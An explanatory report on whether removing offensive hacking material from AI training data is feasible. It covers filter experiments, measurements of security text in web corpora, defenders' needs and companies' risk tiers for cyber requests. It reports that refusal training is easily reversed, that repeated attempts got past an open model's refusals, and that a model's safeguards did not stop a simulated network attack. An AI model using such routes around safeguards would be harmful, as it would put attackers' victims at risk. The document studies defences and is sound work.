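# Filtering offensive cybersecurity content from AI training data

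## What is pretraining filtering, and why consider it for hacking skills?

Pretraining filtering means removing selected material from a language model's training data before training begins. The published experiments mostly concern biology and chemistry, where the worry is that a model might help someone make a weapon. The reasoning is that a model never trained on a technique should be of little help to someone who asks about it, however cleverly they ask. It is much less clear whether this carries over to hacking, because much of the material that teaches people to break into computers also teaches people to defend them.

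### The stages of training

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Developers train the model on text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process in unusual detail.

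Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and gained most of its knowledge at this stage. Mid-training repeats the process on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, weighted toward long documents, reasoning and code. For K2-Horizon, this was 1.9 trillion tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA. About 41 per cent of its mid-training data consists of proposed code changes from public projects, along with the related bug reports and discussions, and another 20 per cent consists of whole code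 repositories. In post-training, the model attempts tasks in an environment such as a sandboxed computer, a verifier scores the outcome, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

A developer can remove material at each of these points: documents in pretraining, repositories and code changes in mid-training, and both texts and tasks in post-training. The 12.1 million accepted code changes that the NVIDIA team used in mid-training must include many fixes for security flaws. Post-training tasks can include exercises that reward a model for breaking into a practice machine. A cyber filter, meaning any procedure that removes security material in this way, leaves a gap if it covers only pretraining. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber data from both the training corpus and the practice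 environments of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, which is the main reason to filter the training data instead.

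### A flaw in an invented program

Suppose offices install a free program called Papercrane on their servers to turn uploaded documents into PDF files. Its programmers set aside a fixed amount of memory for a document's title but forgot to check that the title fits, so an overlong title overwrites whatever is stored in the neighbouring memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the system do what it should not.

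A security researcher notices the flaw, which is a zero-day until Papercrane's maintainers learn of it. To convince them, the researcher builds a document whose title makes the program crash. This document is a proof of concept, and it does little more than show that the flaw is real. With considerably more work, an attacker could build a document that overwrites memory so that the server runs the attacker's own commands, which is called arbitrary code execution. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a flaw to achieve this kind of effect.

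The maintainers fix the program and publish a new version, and the flaw gets a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still present on every server whose owner has not installed the update. An attacker no longer has to discover the flaw, because the fix shows where the missing check was.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks from vulnerable software, separates the same steps in real cases. For a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP, a security analysis explains that poor error handling could let the program write outside its memory, a proof of concept (PoC) makes PHP crash under a memory checker, and an exploit would go further and achieve something like code execution. *CyberDualEval* also notes that public repositories use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a filter that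 trusts these labels will delete some harmless demonstrations and keep some working attacks.

### How a filter works: Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public account of a filter comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, working with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set out to keep models ignorant of biology that could serve as a stepping stone to weapons. They measured this with part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. (Its cybersecurity part is WMDP-Cyber.)

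The filtering pipeline in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* begins with a blocklist. A language model extracted key terms, about 6,000 according to the group's summary, from 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted topics. A plain text search then looks for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them pass without further review, which clears roughly nine in ten with very little computation. The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from the ordinary kind. The classifier is needed because a blocklist cannot distinguish a paper on enhancing a virus from a hospital leaflet that mentions two of the same words. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computation used for training.

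O'Brien and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data, which is the expensive part. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in mid-training. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture, settings and amount of training, so a difference between them comes from the data. The filtering was blunter than the two-step design suggests. For the pretraining data, they used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. They used the classifier only on the mid-training data, and only in the milder of their two main versions.

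The filtered models fell to chance level on the harder form of the biology test, in which the model cannot compare the answer options. Their general ability hardly changed. The more mildly filtered model showed no notable loss on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading, while the more strictly filtered one lost slightly on MMLU. EleutherAI found it surprising that removing around a tenth of the training data, most of it presumably harmless, affected general ability so little.

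The filtered models' resistance to tampering is the more striking result. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on the missing subject, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps, and one failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attack needed little computing power, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They argue that an attacker would instead struggle to get good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars.

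Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. When a passage there contained the answer, they used it nearly as well as the unfiltered model did. The filter had removed stored facts but not the ability to read and apply new ones. The experiment was also small, since 550 billion tokens is about a twenty-seventh of what the largest K2-Horizon model received in pretraining. There is little evidence on larger models, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that removing medical text worked better as its models grew.

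### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with more modest results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1. A large model with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over a whole training corpus, so the experiment used the small one.

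Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so Chen and colleagues measured the loss relative to that baseline. The model's margin above guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, a reduction of about a third. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or related natural sciences. The effect is small in absolute terms, at just under three points, and the model was not far above chance to begin with.

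When the large model double-checked the small one's decisions, accuracy on the harmful questions rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not sufficiently resemble real web pages. A high F1 score on such documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on the actual corpus. Casper and colleagues also mention a filter that had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and conclude that success may depend on implementation details that developers seldom publish.

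### Why try it for hacking

The case for filtering rests mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an excessively flattering GPT-4o update. The developer can do none of this once the weights are public. A released model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this training as often easy to reverse. In the institute's own tests, reversing it was hardly necessary, because the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

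The other half of the argument is that models' hacking skills have become serious. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model, achieved it on none. However, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without active defenders in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

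Kimi K3's zero is only limited reassurance, because open models are not far behind closed ones. UK AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It also warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps, such as that of Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If they do, no refusal or monitor will stop people who download them from using their hacking skills. If a model never acquired those skills, people would at least have to teach it first.

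### The main doubt

Nearly all writing about the Papercrane flaw is useful to several kinds of reader. Programmers can learn from the maintainers' fix to check lengths, and attackers can learn from it where to aim. An office can test its own server with the proof of concept. A detection engineer, who writes rules that recognise attacks from their traces, has to describe what a malicious document looks like, and a programming course may use the flaw as a lesson on memory. A blocklist of security terms would catch all of these texts, and a classifier would have to decide which are harmful even though that depends largely on who is reading.

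Some experimental evidence suggests that this overlap is worse in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that marks hazardous passages in training data instead of deleting them. In biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to protect the model's useful abilities. In cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the field, because harmless security knowledge lay closer to the hazardous kind and the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions. Casper and colleagues also list offensive hacking and defensive security among the intertwined abilities for which the value of filtering remains an open question.

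Another difficulty is that hacking skill may be too general to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, where it has done poorly. The details of a particular virus are that kind of precise knowledge. Building an exploit for Papercrane takes some specific facts, but it also takes patience in debugging and an understanding of how programs use memory, which a model learns from ordinary code. If most of the skill comes from ordinary code, removing every exploit from the training data could have little effect.

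A model trained with a successful cyber filter should still be able to explain the Papercrane flaw, write the repair and draft the detection rule, and it should program as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. But it should fail to turn the flaw into commands that run on someone's unpatched server. Developers would have to test this on real exploit tasks, because a filter could lower the model's score on multiple-choice questions without reducing its practical skill. The model would also have to keep failing when it can look up the CVE, and after a user fine-tunes it on published exploits, which are probably much easier to collect than expert-labelled papers on pathogens. Even then, the filter protects only as long as no comparable unfiltered model is free to download.

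## How much attack material is in the data that models learn from?

Published measurements suggest that text about computer security makes up between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the web data that language models learn from. Only some of that text is about attacks, and none of the measurements separates it from text about defence. They also leave out most of what a model can learn about security from ordinary program code.

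### The public sources

The CVE catalogue is the easiest source to count. *CVE statistics & trends*, a live summary by the vendor TridentStack, showed 417,636 entries when the total for 2026 was 83,499. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, so the catalogue now holds somewhat more than 430,000. The total for all of 2025 was about 48,000. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code for flaws with AI tools.

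Most entries contain little that an attacker could use directly. *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026) merges 64 public sources into one collection, which includes 340,536 CVE descriptions averaging 47 words each. A description of the Papercrane flaw would name the affected versions and mention that an overlong title corrupts memory, but it would not explain how to use this to take control of the server.

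The material in exploit archives is closer to working attacks, but there is much less of it. Exploit-DB, the best-known archive, has more than 50,000 entries. After removing duplicates, Ampel and Samtani had 46,653 texts from exploit archives, averaging 240 words, or about 11 million words in total. Code takes more tokens per word than prose, but even at four tokens a word, these texts would make up about three millionths of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), includes well over 2,000 exploits as ready-made modules. GitHub hosts many more exploits but keeps no register of them, and the inconsistent labels noted in *CyberDualEval* make an automatic count unreliable.

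For several other sources, the best figures come from teams that gathered security text to train specialised models. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) did this for *Primus*, an open dataset from the security company Trend Micro, and Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) did so for a model called *RedSage*. Figures for question-and-answer sites and research papers come from *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* (2021), which sorted texts by topic labels and keywords. The malware figure comes from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), whose team ran a virus scanner over a large open collection of code. All the figures except the malware one cover only samples that a team chose to gather, so the true totals are higher.

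| Source | Size of the sample | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker forums and dark-web markets | 6.97 million posts | Ampel and Samtani |
| Flaws reported to companies for a reward (bug bounties) | 9,453 reports | Ampel and Samtani |
| Write-ups of hacking competitions, from one site | 596 documents, 11.0 million tokens | Suryanto and colleagues |
| Hacking articles and tutorials | 2,386 documents, 23.7 million tokens | Suryanto and colleagues |
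| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques | 1,655 pages, 8.0 million tokens | Suryanto and colleagues |
| Security companies' websites | 76,919 pages, 65.8 million tokens | Yu and colleagues |
| Threat reports, in short summaries | 11,317 documents, 0.9 million tokens | Yu and colleagues |
| Security posts on Stack Exchange | 41,162, against 4.84 million others | *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* |
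| Security research papers | 12,132 preprints | *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* |
| Known malware in public code | 59,442 of 654 million files | *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* |

The forum figure is the largest and probably the least informative. About 3.1 million of the posts come from a single archive of dark-web markets, and fewer than a quarter of the documents in the whole collection contain a threat-intelligence keyword. The competition write-ups are few but long, averaging more than 18,000 tokens. Players in these competitions break into practice machines to retrieve a hidden string, then describe the whole attack in order. Such documents are probably far more useful than their number suggests for teaching a model how one step of an attack leads to the next. Conference talks are missing from the table because many exist mainly as video, and only slides, transcripts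 and accompanying papers reach a text corpus.

Leaked malware source makes up 0.009 per cent of files in the public code, and the StarCoder team deleted what the scanner found. A scanner of this kind recognises only malware that resembles known samples. Malware also consists partly of ordinary code. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) compared malware source with ten open-source projects and found up to 210 shared fragments of more than five lines. Every fragment shared with the Linux kernel belonged to zlib, a widely used compression library.

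### Primus-FineWeb

Yu and colleagues searched FineWeb to find out how much security text the web contains beyond the known sources. FineWeb is a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Yu and colleagues began with 674,848 seed documents containing 191 million tokens. Vulnerability records made up 83 per cent of the documents and about half of the tokens, and security companies' web pages made up another third of the tokens. The rest included Wikipedia articles, books, news and descriptions of malware. The researchers trained a classifier with the seed documents as positive examples and ten times as many random FineWeb documents as negative ones. The classifier was based on TinyBERT, a language model small enough to run over trillions of tokens.

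Trend Micro built its *Primus-FineWeb* dataset by using the classifier to give every FineWeb document a score between 0 and 1. To choose a cut-off, the team divided the scores into bands, sampled 50 documents from each and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of them concerned security. The proportion that did was above 60 per cent in the higher bands but fell below half for scores under 0.003, so the team kept every document that scored above 0.003. This left 20.3 million documents and 15.3 billion tokens. Five-sixths of those tokens were duplicates, and the published dataset contains 3.39 million documents and 2.57 billion tokens.

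The 15.3 billion tokens are about 0.10 per cent of FineWeb. This is a better estimate than one based on the smaller figure, because FineWeb also contains many repeats across its successive crawls. But the estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to a score of 0.9 leaves only 1.21 billion tokens before deduplication, or 0.008 per cent. Around the chosen cut-off, roughly half of the text is unrelated to security. Some real security text scores below the cut-off, where the number of documents grows quickly.

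### Mahara's extraction from Common Crawl

In *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, Mahara (2025) looked at links between sites instead of the text on their pages. Common Crawl publishes a graph of more than 100 million web domains and 1.8 billion links between them. Mahara took a list of known security sites and ran the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups of domains that are more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the graph. Mahara treated the group around the known sites as the security community.

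Common Crawl's index listed 72.8 million pages on those sites, too many for Mahara to download and classify. Mahara instead looked up their addresses in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb with 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. About 4 per cent of the pages were there, containing 3 billion tokens, or about 0.23 per cent of FineWeb-Edu. Deduplication reduced these 2.87 million pages to 684,016, with 714 million tokens. The search took eight hours, a fraction of the time a web-scale classifier needs.

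Two further measurements used classifiers. Suryanto and colleagues trained one on millions of posts and papers already labeled by topic, from Reddit, Stack Exchange and a preprint archive, then ran it over a later version of FineWeb with 17.2 trillion tokens. Trend Micro applied its own method to Nemotron-CC, another cleaned version of Common Crawl, to make *Primus-Nemotron-CC*. NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC and reports that it has 6.3 trillion tokens.

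| Measurement | Corpus | Security text found (tokens, before deduplication) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | FineWeb, about 15 trillion | 15.3 billion | 0.10% |
| *Primus-Nemotron-CC* | Nemotron-CC, 6.3 trillion | 8.31 billion | 0.13% |
| Mahara | FineWeb-Edu, 1.3 trillion | 3 billion | 0.23% |
| Suryanto and colleagues | FineWeb, 17.2 trillion | 89.8 billion | 0.52% |

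The fivefold gap between the two FineWeb results is too large to come from the later crawls alone. Suryanto and colleagues trained their classifier on what forum users label as security, which is probably a broader category than CVE records and company pages. The classifier may also have flagged more unrelated text. Their text also gives a share of 0.77 per cent, but their token counts imply 0.52.

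### What the web measurements miss

All four measurements start from corpora that have already been cleaned, and the cleaning removes some security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, explain why Cisco did not start from FineWeb when it built a security model. FineWeb keeps only pages that a language detector rates as English with a score of at least 0.65, and a CVE record full of version numbers and package names can fall below that. Another common quality filter rejected a page from ATT&CK. A developer who trains on FineWeb alone therefore misses some of these records, but can recover them by adding data from GitHub or the CVE catalogue.

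The language detector also excludes material in other languages. Of the forum posts that Ampel and Samtani could link to a CVE, 30 per cent were mostly in Cyrillic script.

The Primus classifier may miss pages that consist mostly of exploit code with little commentary, because its seed documents had no category for exploit code. Mahara's method would miss security discussions on general sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia unless the algorithm happened to place the whole site in the security group. It also counts every page on a security company's site, whether or not the page is about security, which could inflate its count considerably. Cisco's crawler started from security sites and followed links only from pages that looked relevant, and the team still discarded about 90 per cent of the files as irrelevant or poor in quality.

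The measurements are also getting old. The FineWeb data that Suryanto and colleagues used ends in December 2024, and they found that the proportion of security text rose steadily from one crawl to the next. The CVE catalogue has grown by about 100,000 entries in 2026, so a corpus gathered now probably contains more security text.

Post-training data often has a higher share of security content than pretraining data. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched eight open datasets and estimated that 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of the prompts concerned security. These datasets are tiny compared with a web corpus.

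### Security knowledge in ordinary code

The Stack v2, the code collection that the StarCoder team scanned for malware, has about 900 billion tokens, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember* (2025). Besides source files, it includes bug reports, proposed code changes and documentation. Much of what a model could learn about security from this material is not labeled as security content.

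The Papercrane flaw would leave several traces of this kind. A user reports that the program crashes on a long title. A maintainer adds two lines that check the length, with the commit message "handle long titles". Another adds a test containing a document with an overlong title, so that the maintainers will notice if the bug returns, and the release notes mention a fix for a crash. The test document triggers the flaw in unpatched versions, as the researcher's proof of concept does, but all of these texts could be written without the word "vulnerability".

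The labelled cases alone give a very low figure. Ampel and Samtani include 8,293 code changes that another dataset had linked to CVEs, while the NVIDIA team's mid-training data contains about 1,500 times as many code changes. The number of security fixes in such data must be much higher than the labelled count, because many flaws never receive a CVE. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (jericho.blog, 2026) reports that VulnDB, a commercial database, lists more than 116,000 such flaws. Reporting habits also vary. The Linux kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh complains that companies such as Apple and Microsoft request CVEs only for flaws they consider severe, while open-source projects have to report everything because they cannot know how people use their code.

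Better labels would not solve the problem, because of the maintainer's point about use. A missing length check is a nuisance in a program that one person runs on their own files, but it gives attackers a way in when the same code runs on a public server. Someone reading only the code change often cannot tell which case applies. Searching for CVE numbers does not help much either, since only about a tenth of the texts in the exploit archives contain one.

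Collections of security text contain little of this material. The training corpus for *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), a security language model, has 13.6 billion tokens of text and 53.3 million tokens of code, so code is about 0.4 per cent of it. If 1 per cent of The Stack v2 teaches something about flaws and how to fix them, such collections could be missing 9 billion tokens, more than half the amount that Yu and colleagues found in a web corpus about seventeen times the size. The 1 per cent figure is an assumption.

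### How much harmless text a filter would remove

Because security text is so rare, a classifier that makes few mistakes can still remove more harmless text than security text. The result depends on the share of security text in the corpus (*s*), the proportion of it that the classifier catches (its recall, *r*) and the proportion of other text that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate, *f*). For each token of security text removed, the number of harmless tokens lost is

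*f* (1 − *s*) / (*r* *s*).

If a corpus of 1 trillion tokens has the 0.10 per cent share of security text measured in Primus, it contains 1 billion tokens of security text. A filter with an assumed recall of 90 per cent would remove 0.9 billion of them. With an assumed false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, it would also remove about 5 billion of the other 999 billion tokens. That is about 5.6 tokens of other text for each token of security text, so only 15 per cent of the deleted text would be about security.

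| False-positive rate (assumed) | Harmless tokens lost per security token, at a share of 0.10% | The same, at a share of 0.52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The RedSage classifier gives some idea of realistic false-positive rates. On its validation set it had a precision of 93.8 per cent, a recall of 90.2 per cent and an accuracy of 97.3 per cent, which implies that about 17 per cent of the set was security text and that the false-positive rate was about 1.2 per cent. The rate must have been lower on FineWeb, where the classifier flagged only 0.51 per cent of all documents, including any false positives. But a false-positive rate of 0.42 per cent would still make a true share of 0.1 per cent look like 0.51 per cent. The Primus and RedSage results could therefore reflect similar amounts of security text, and the right-hand column of the table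 may be too optimistic.

Keyword lists do worse than classifiers. Cisco's list of about 800 terms caught most of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones, so Kassianik and colleagues trained a classifier to replace it. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924.

In total, the filter in the example deletes about 5.9 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* removed a far larger share with little effect on general ability, so the volume alone should not harm the model. The kind of text removed by mistake matters more. A classifier is much more likely to mistake a guide to configuring a network or debugging a memory error for security text than it is to mistake a recipe. If technical writing and code make up a tenth of the corpus and all the false positives fall there (both assumptions), the filter would remove 5 per cent of the material from which the model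 learns to program and run computers.

The calculation so far also assumes that all security text should be removed. If one in ten of the tokens in that text described attacks, which is another assumption, the filter would delete 0.09 billion tokens of attack material and 5.8 billion tokens of everything else, or roughly 65 other tokens for each attack token.

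## Can defenders do their work without attack knowledge?

Even a filter that recognised attack material perfectly would remove documents that defenders use. How much this would affect defenders depends on their job. A penetration tester needs nearly all of this material, while a detection engineer or a malware analyst mostly needs to recognise attacks that other people have carried out.

### Three jobs

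An advisory is enough to show a penetration tester that a client's version of Papercrane is vulnerable. But the client may also want to know whether an intruder could get from the PDF server to the payroll records. To find out, the tester needs a working exploit and then has to collect passwords and move from machine to machine as an intruder would. Testers rely on proofs of concept, exploit modules such as those in Metasploit, write-ups of earlier attacks and manuals for the systems under test. A cyber filter would be designed to remove all of these except the manuals.

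A detection engineer writes rules that detect an attacker's behaviour, often in Sigma, a format for searching logs, or YARA, a format for matching patterns in files. After an attack on Papercrane, a Sigma rule could raise an alert whenever the PDF converter starts a command shell, which it has no ordinary reason to do, and a YARA rule could match features that the malicious documents share. Engineers often label each rule with the technique it detects in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, to see which techniques they have no rule for. Their sources include threat reports, incident reports, ATT&CK pages, recorded logs and other people's rules. They need to know what traces an attack leaves, and they can usually learn this without being able to carry out the attack. To test a rule, though, someone has to run the attack or replay a recording of it.

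A malware analyst takes a malicious program apart to learn what it steals, which computers it contacts and how to remove it. The program usually arrives without its source code, so the analyst reads its low-level instructions or watches it run on an isolated machine. Processor manuals and operating-system documentation explain most of what the instructions do. Earlier reports on related malware explain the rest, such as how it hides from antivirus software. Leaked malware source code is useful for comparison, but the analyst seldom has it for the program at hand.

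AI developers who offer verified users fewer restrictions divide the jobs similarly. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, individuals and organisations can apply for a tier that covers malware analysis, detection engineering and incident response. Penetration testing and exploit development require a higher tier, open only to organisations, with a default limit of 75 people each. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes the same division. Both companies evidently think that most defenders don't need help with attacks. But the lower tier exists because ordinary safeguards also hinder defensive work, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models.

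### One vulnerability, five documents

On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw to Meta, the company behind React, a free JavaScript library that many websites use to build their pages. The flaw, in code that runs on the website's server, let an outsider run commands there without logging in. It has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. React and Vercel, which makes a popular framework built on React, released patches on 3 December (Davidson, 2025, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*).

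Over the following days, people published an advisory, a patch, proofs of concept, detection rules and incident reports. Suppose a model's developer could remove any one of these kinds of document from the training data, for React2Shell and every other flaw. Defenders could still look up the removed documents, but the model would have learned nothing from them.

A security advisory names the affected software and tells people what to install. INCIBE's *Exploitation of the React2Shell vulnerability (CVE-2025-55182)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how quickly development teams started their incident-response procedures after the news. A model that had never read advisories would probably be worse at judging which of a hundred pending updates to install first. Filtering out advisories would do little to hinder attackers, because an advisory normally leaves out how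 to trigger the flaw, and attackers could work out the affected versions from the patch.

The patch reveals much more. As with Papercrane, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was and roughly what kind of input would have triggered it. The security company Datadog used the React patch to identify the type of flaw, which lets an outsider tamper with the template from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Attackers can do the same. Socura, another security company, reports attempted attacks on decoy servers within hours of the release, and infers that the attackers either knew about the flaw beforehand or quickly worked it out from the patch.

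A more recent case, PHP2Shell, involved flaws in the PHP language. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while programmers prepared a fix that changed about 200 files. One of the leaks that ended the secrecy came from a software supplier, Chainguard, which published ready-built copies containing the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came four days before the official patches, too early to have relied on them, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

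Losing patches would hurt defenders more than losing any of the other four kinds of document, because patches are a model's main examples of how to repair a flaw correctly. Most patches carry no security label, so in practice a filter will leave them in, and the model will keep learning from them where flaws tend to occur.

A proof of concept saves an attacker the work of turning knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit. That work took some time even for React2Shell. Datadog found that a first attempt, published a few hours after the announcement, did not work. Davidson dates the first real public proof of concept to about 30 hours after disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms a working exploit on the afternoon of 4 December and a Metasploit module a day later. On 5 December the American cybersecurity agency CISA also added the flaw to its list of flaws known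 to be exploited. Trend Micro eventually counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality, some of which could bypass web firewalls or scan for victims automatically.

Defenders use the same proof-of-concept code to check that a patch or firewall rule stops the attack. They do not always need it. Davidson, for example, praised scanners that were very effective at detecting unpatched sites. A penetration tester would still be worse off without it, because a scanner does not show how far an intruder could get. Removing proofs of concept from the training data would probably hurt attackers more than defenders, and inexperienced attackers the most. The skilled groups had begun attacking before any working exploit was public.

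Detection rules reveal the least about the flaw. The security firm TrustedSec published rules for Linux servers that watch for commands intruders commonly run once they are inside, such as one that shows which account they are using. These rules would also catch many other intrusions. They would not help anyone break in, though an attacker who read them would learn which commands to avoid. A model trained without such examples would be less useful to detection engineers.

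Incident reports describe what intruders did after they got in. Reports on React2Shell list the malware that attackers installed, which tells other defenders what to look for. Defenders can also learn caution from them. Sophos observed a tool that other researchers had linked to North Korea, but judged its own data insufficient to support the link. Attackers can learn from the same reports which tools investigators already recognise.

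A model trained on everything except proof-of-concept exploits would still learn which software had flaws, where the flaws were and what intruders did after exploiting them. It would lack examples of how to turn a known flaw into a reliable exploit.

### How companies sort requests by risk

Companies that run AI models already have to separate attack from defence when they decide which requests to refuse. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it monitored three categories of use. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the model's published safety documentation, gives an example of each. Prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm, has almost no benign purpose. High-risk dual use, such as exploit development, has some benign purposes but could cause significant harm. Dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities, is often benign.

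For Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, Anthropic divided the third category and added a benign one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
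| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow |

Debugging malware and taking it apart require nearly the same knowledge, but they are at opposite ends of this table because people use that knowledge for different purposes. Anthropic relies even more on the person's purpose for high-risk dual use, where legitimate and harmful cases differ by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

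OpenAI demonstrated this approach with the React2Shell vulnerability, asking its models to write a proof of concept from the published CVE entry and the React team's announcement. The default GPT-5.5 refused but offered to write a version scanner or detection rules. With the restrictions loosened for verified defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists, built a program that could, and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. Users with different levels of access therefore got different answers from models with much the same knowledge, which would be impossible if a filter had removed that knowledge for everyone.

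*Navigating Dual-Use*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, recommends looking beyond what users say and weighing how harmful a request is likely to be, how much expertise the answer would supply, the user's history and the timing. For example, a provider might refuse to write an exploit for a newly published flaw but allow one for an old flaw that most people have patched. Irregular also lists responses between allowing and refusing, such as monitoring the user or asking for identification.

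Two years later, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, proposed ignoring stated purpose altogether. They had found that three leading models refused a request and then complied with an identical one that merely had a different introduction. In their framework, experts rate the technical content of a request on five scales:

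- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users would make such a request

### Documents have no users

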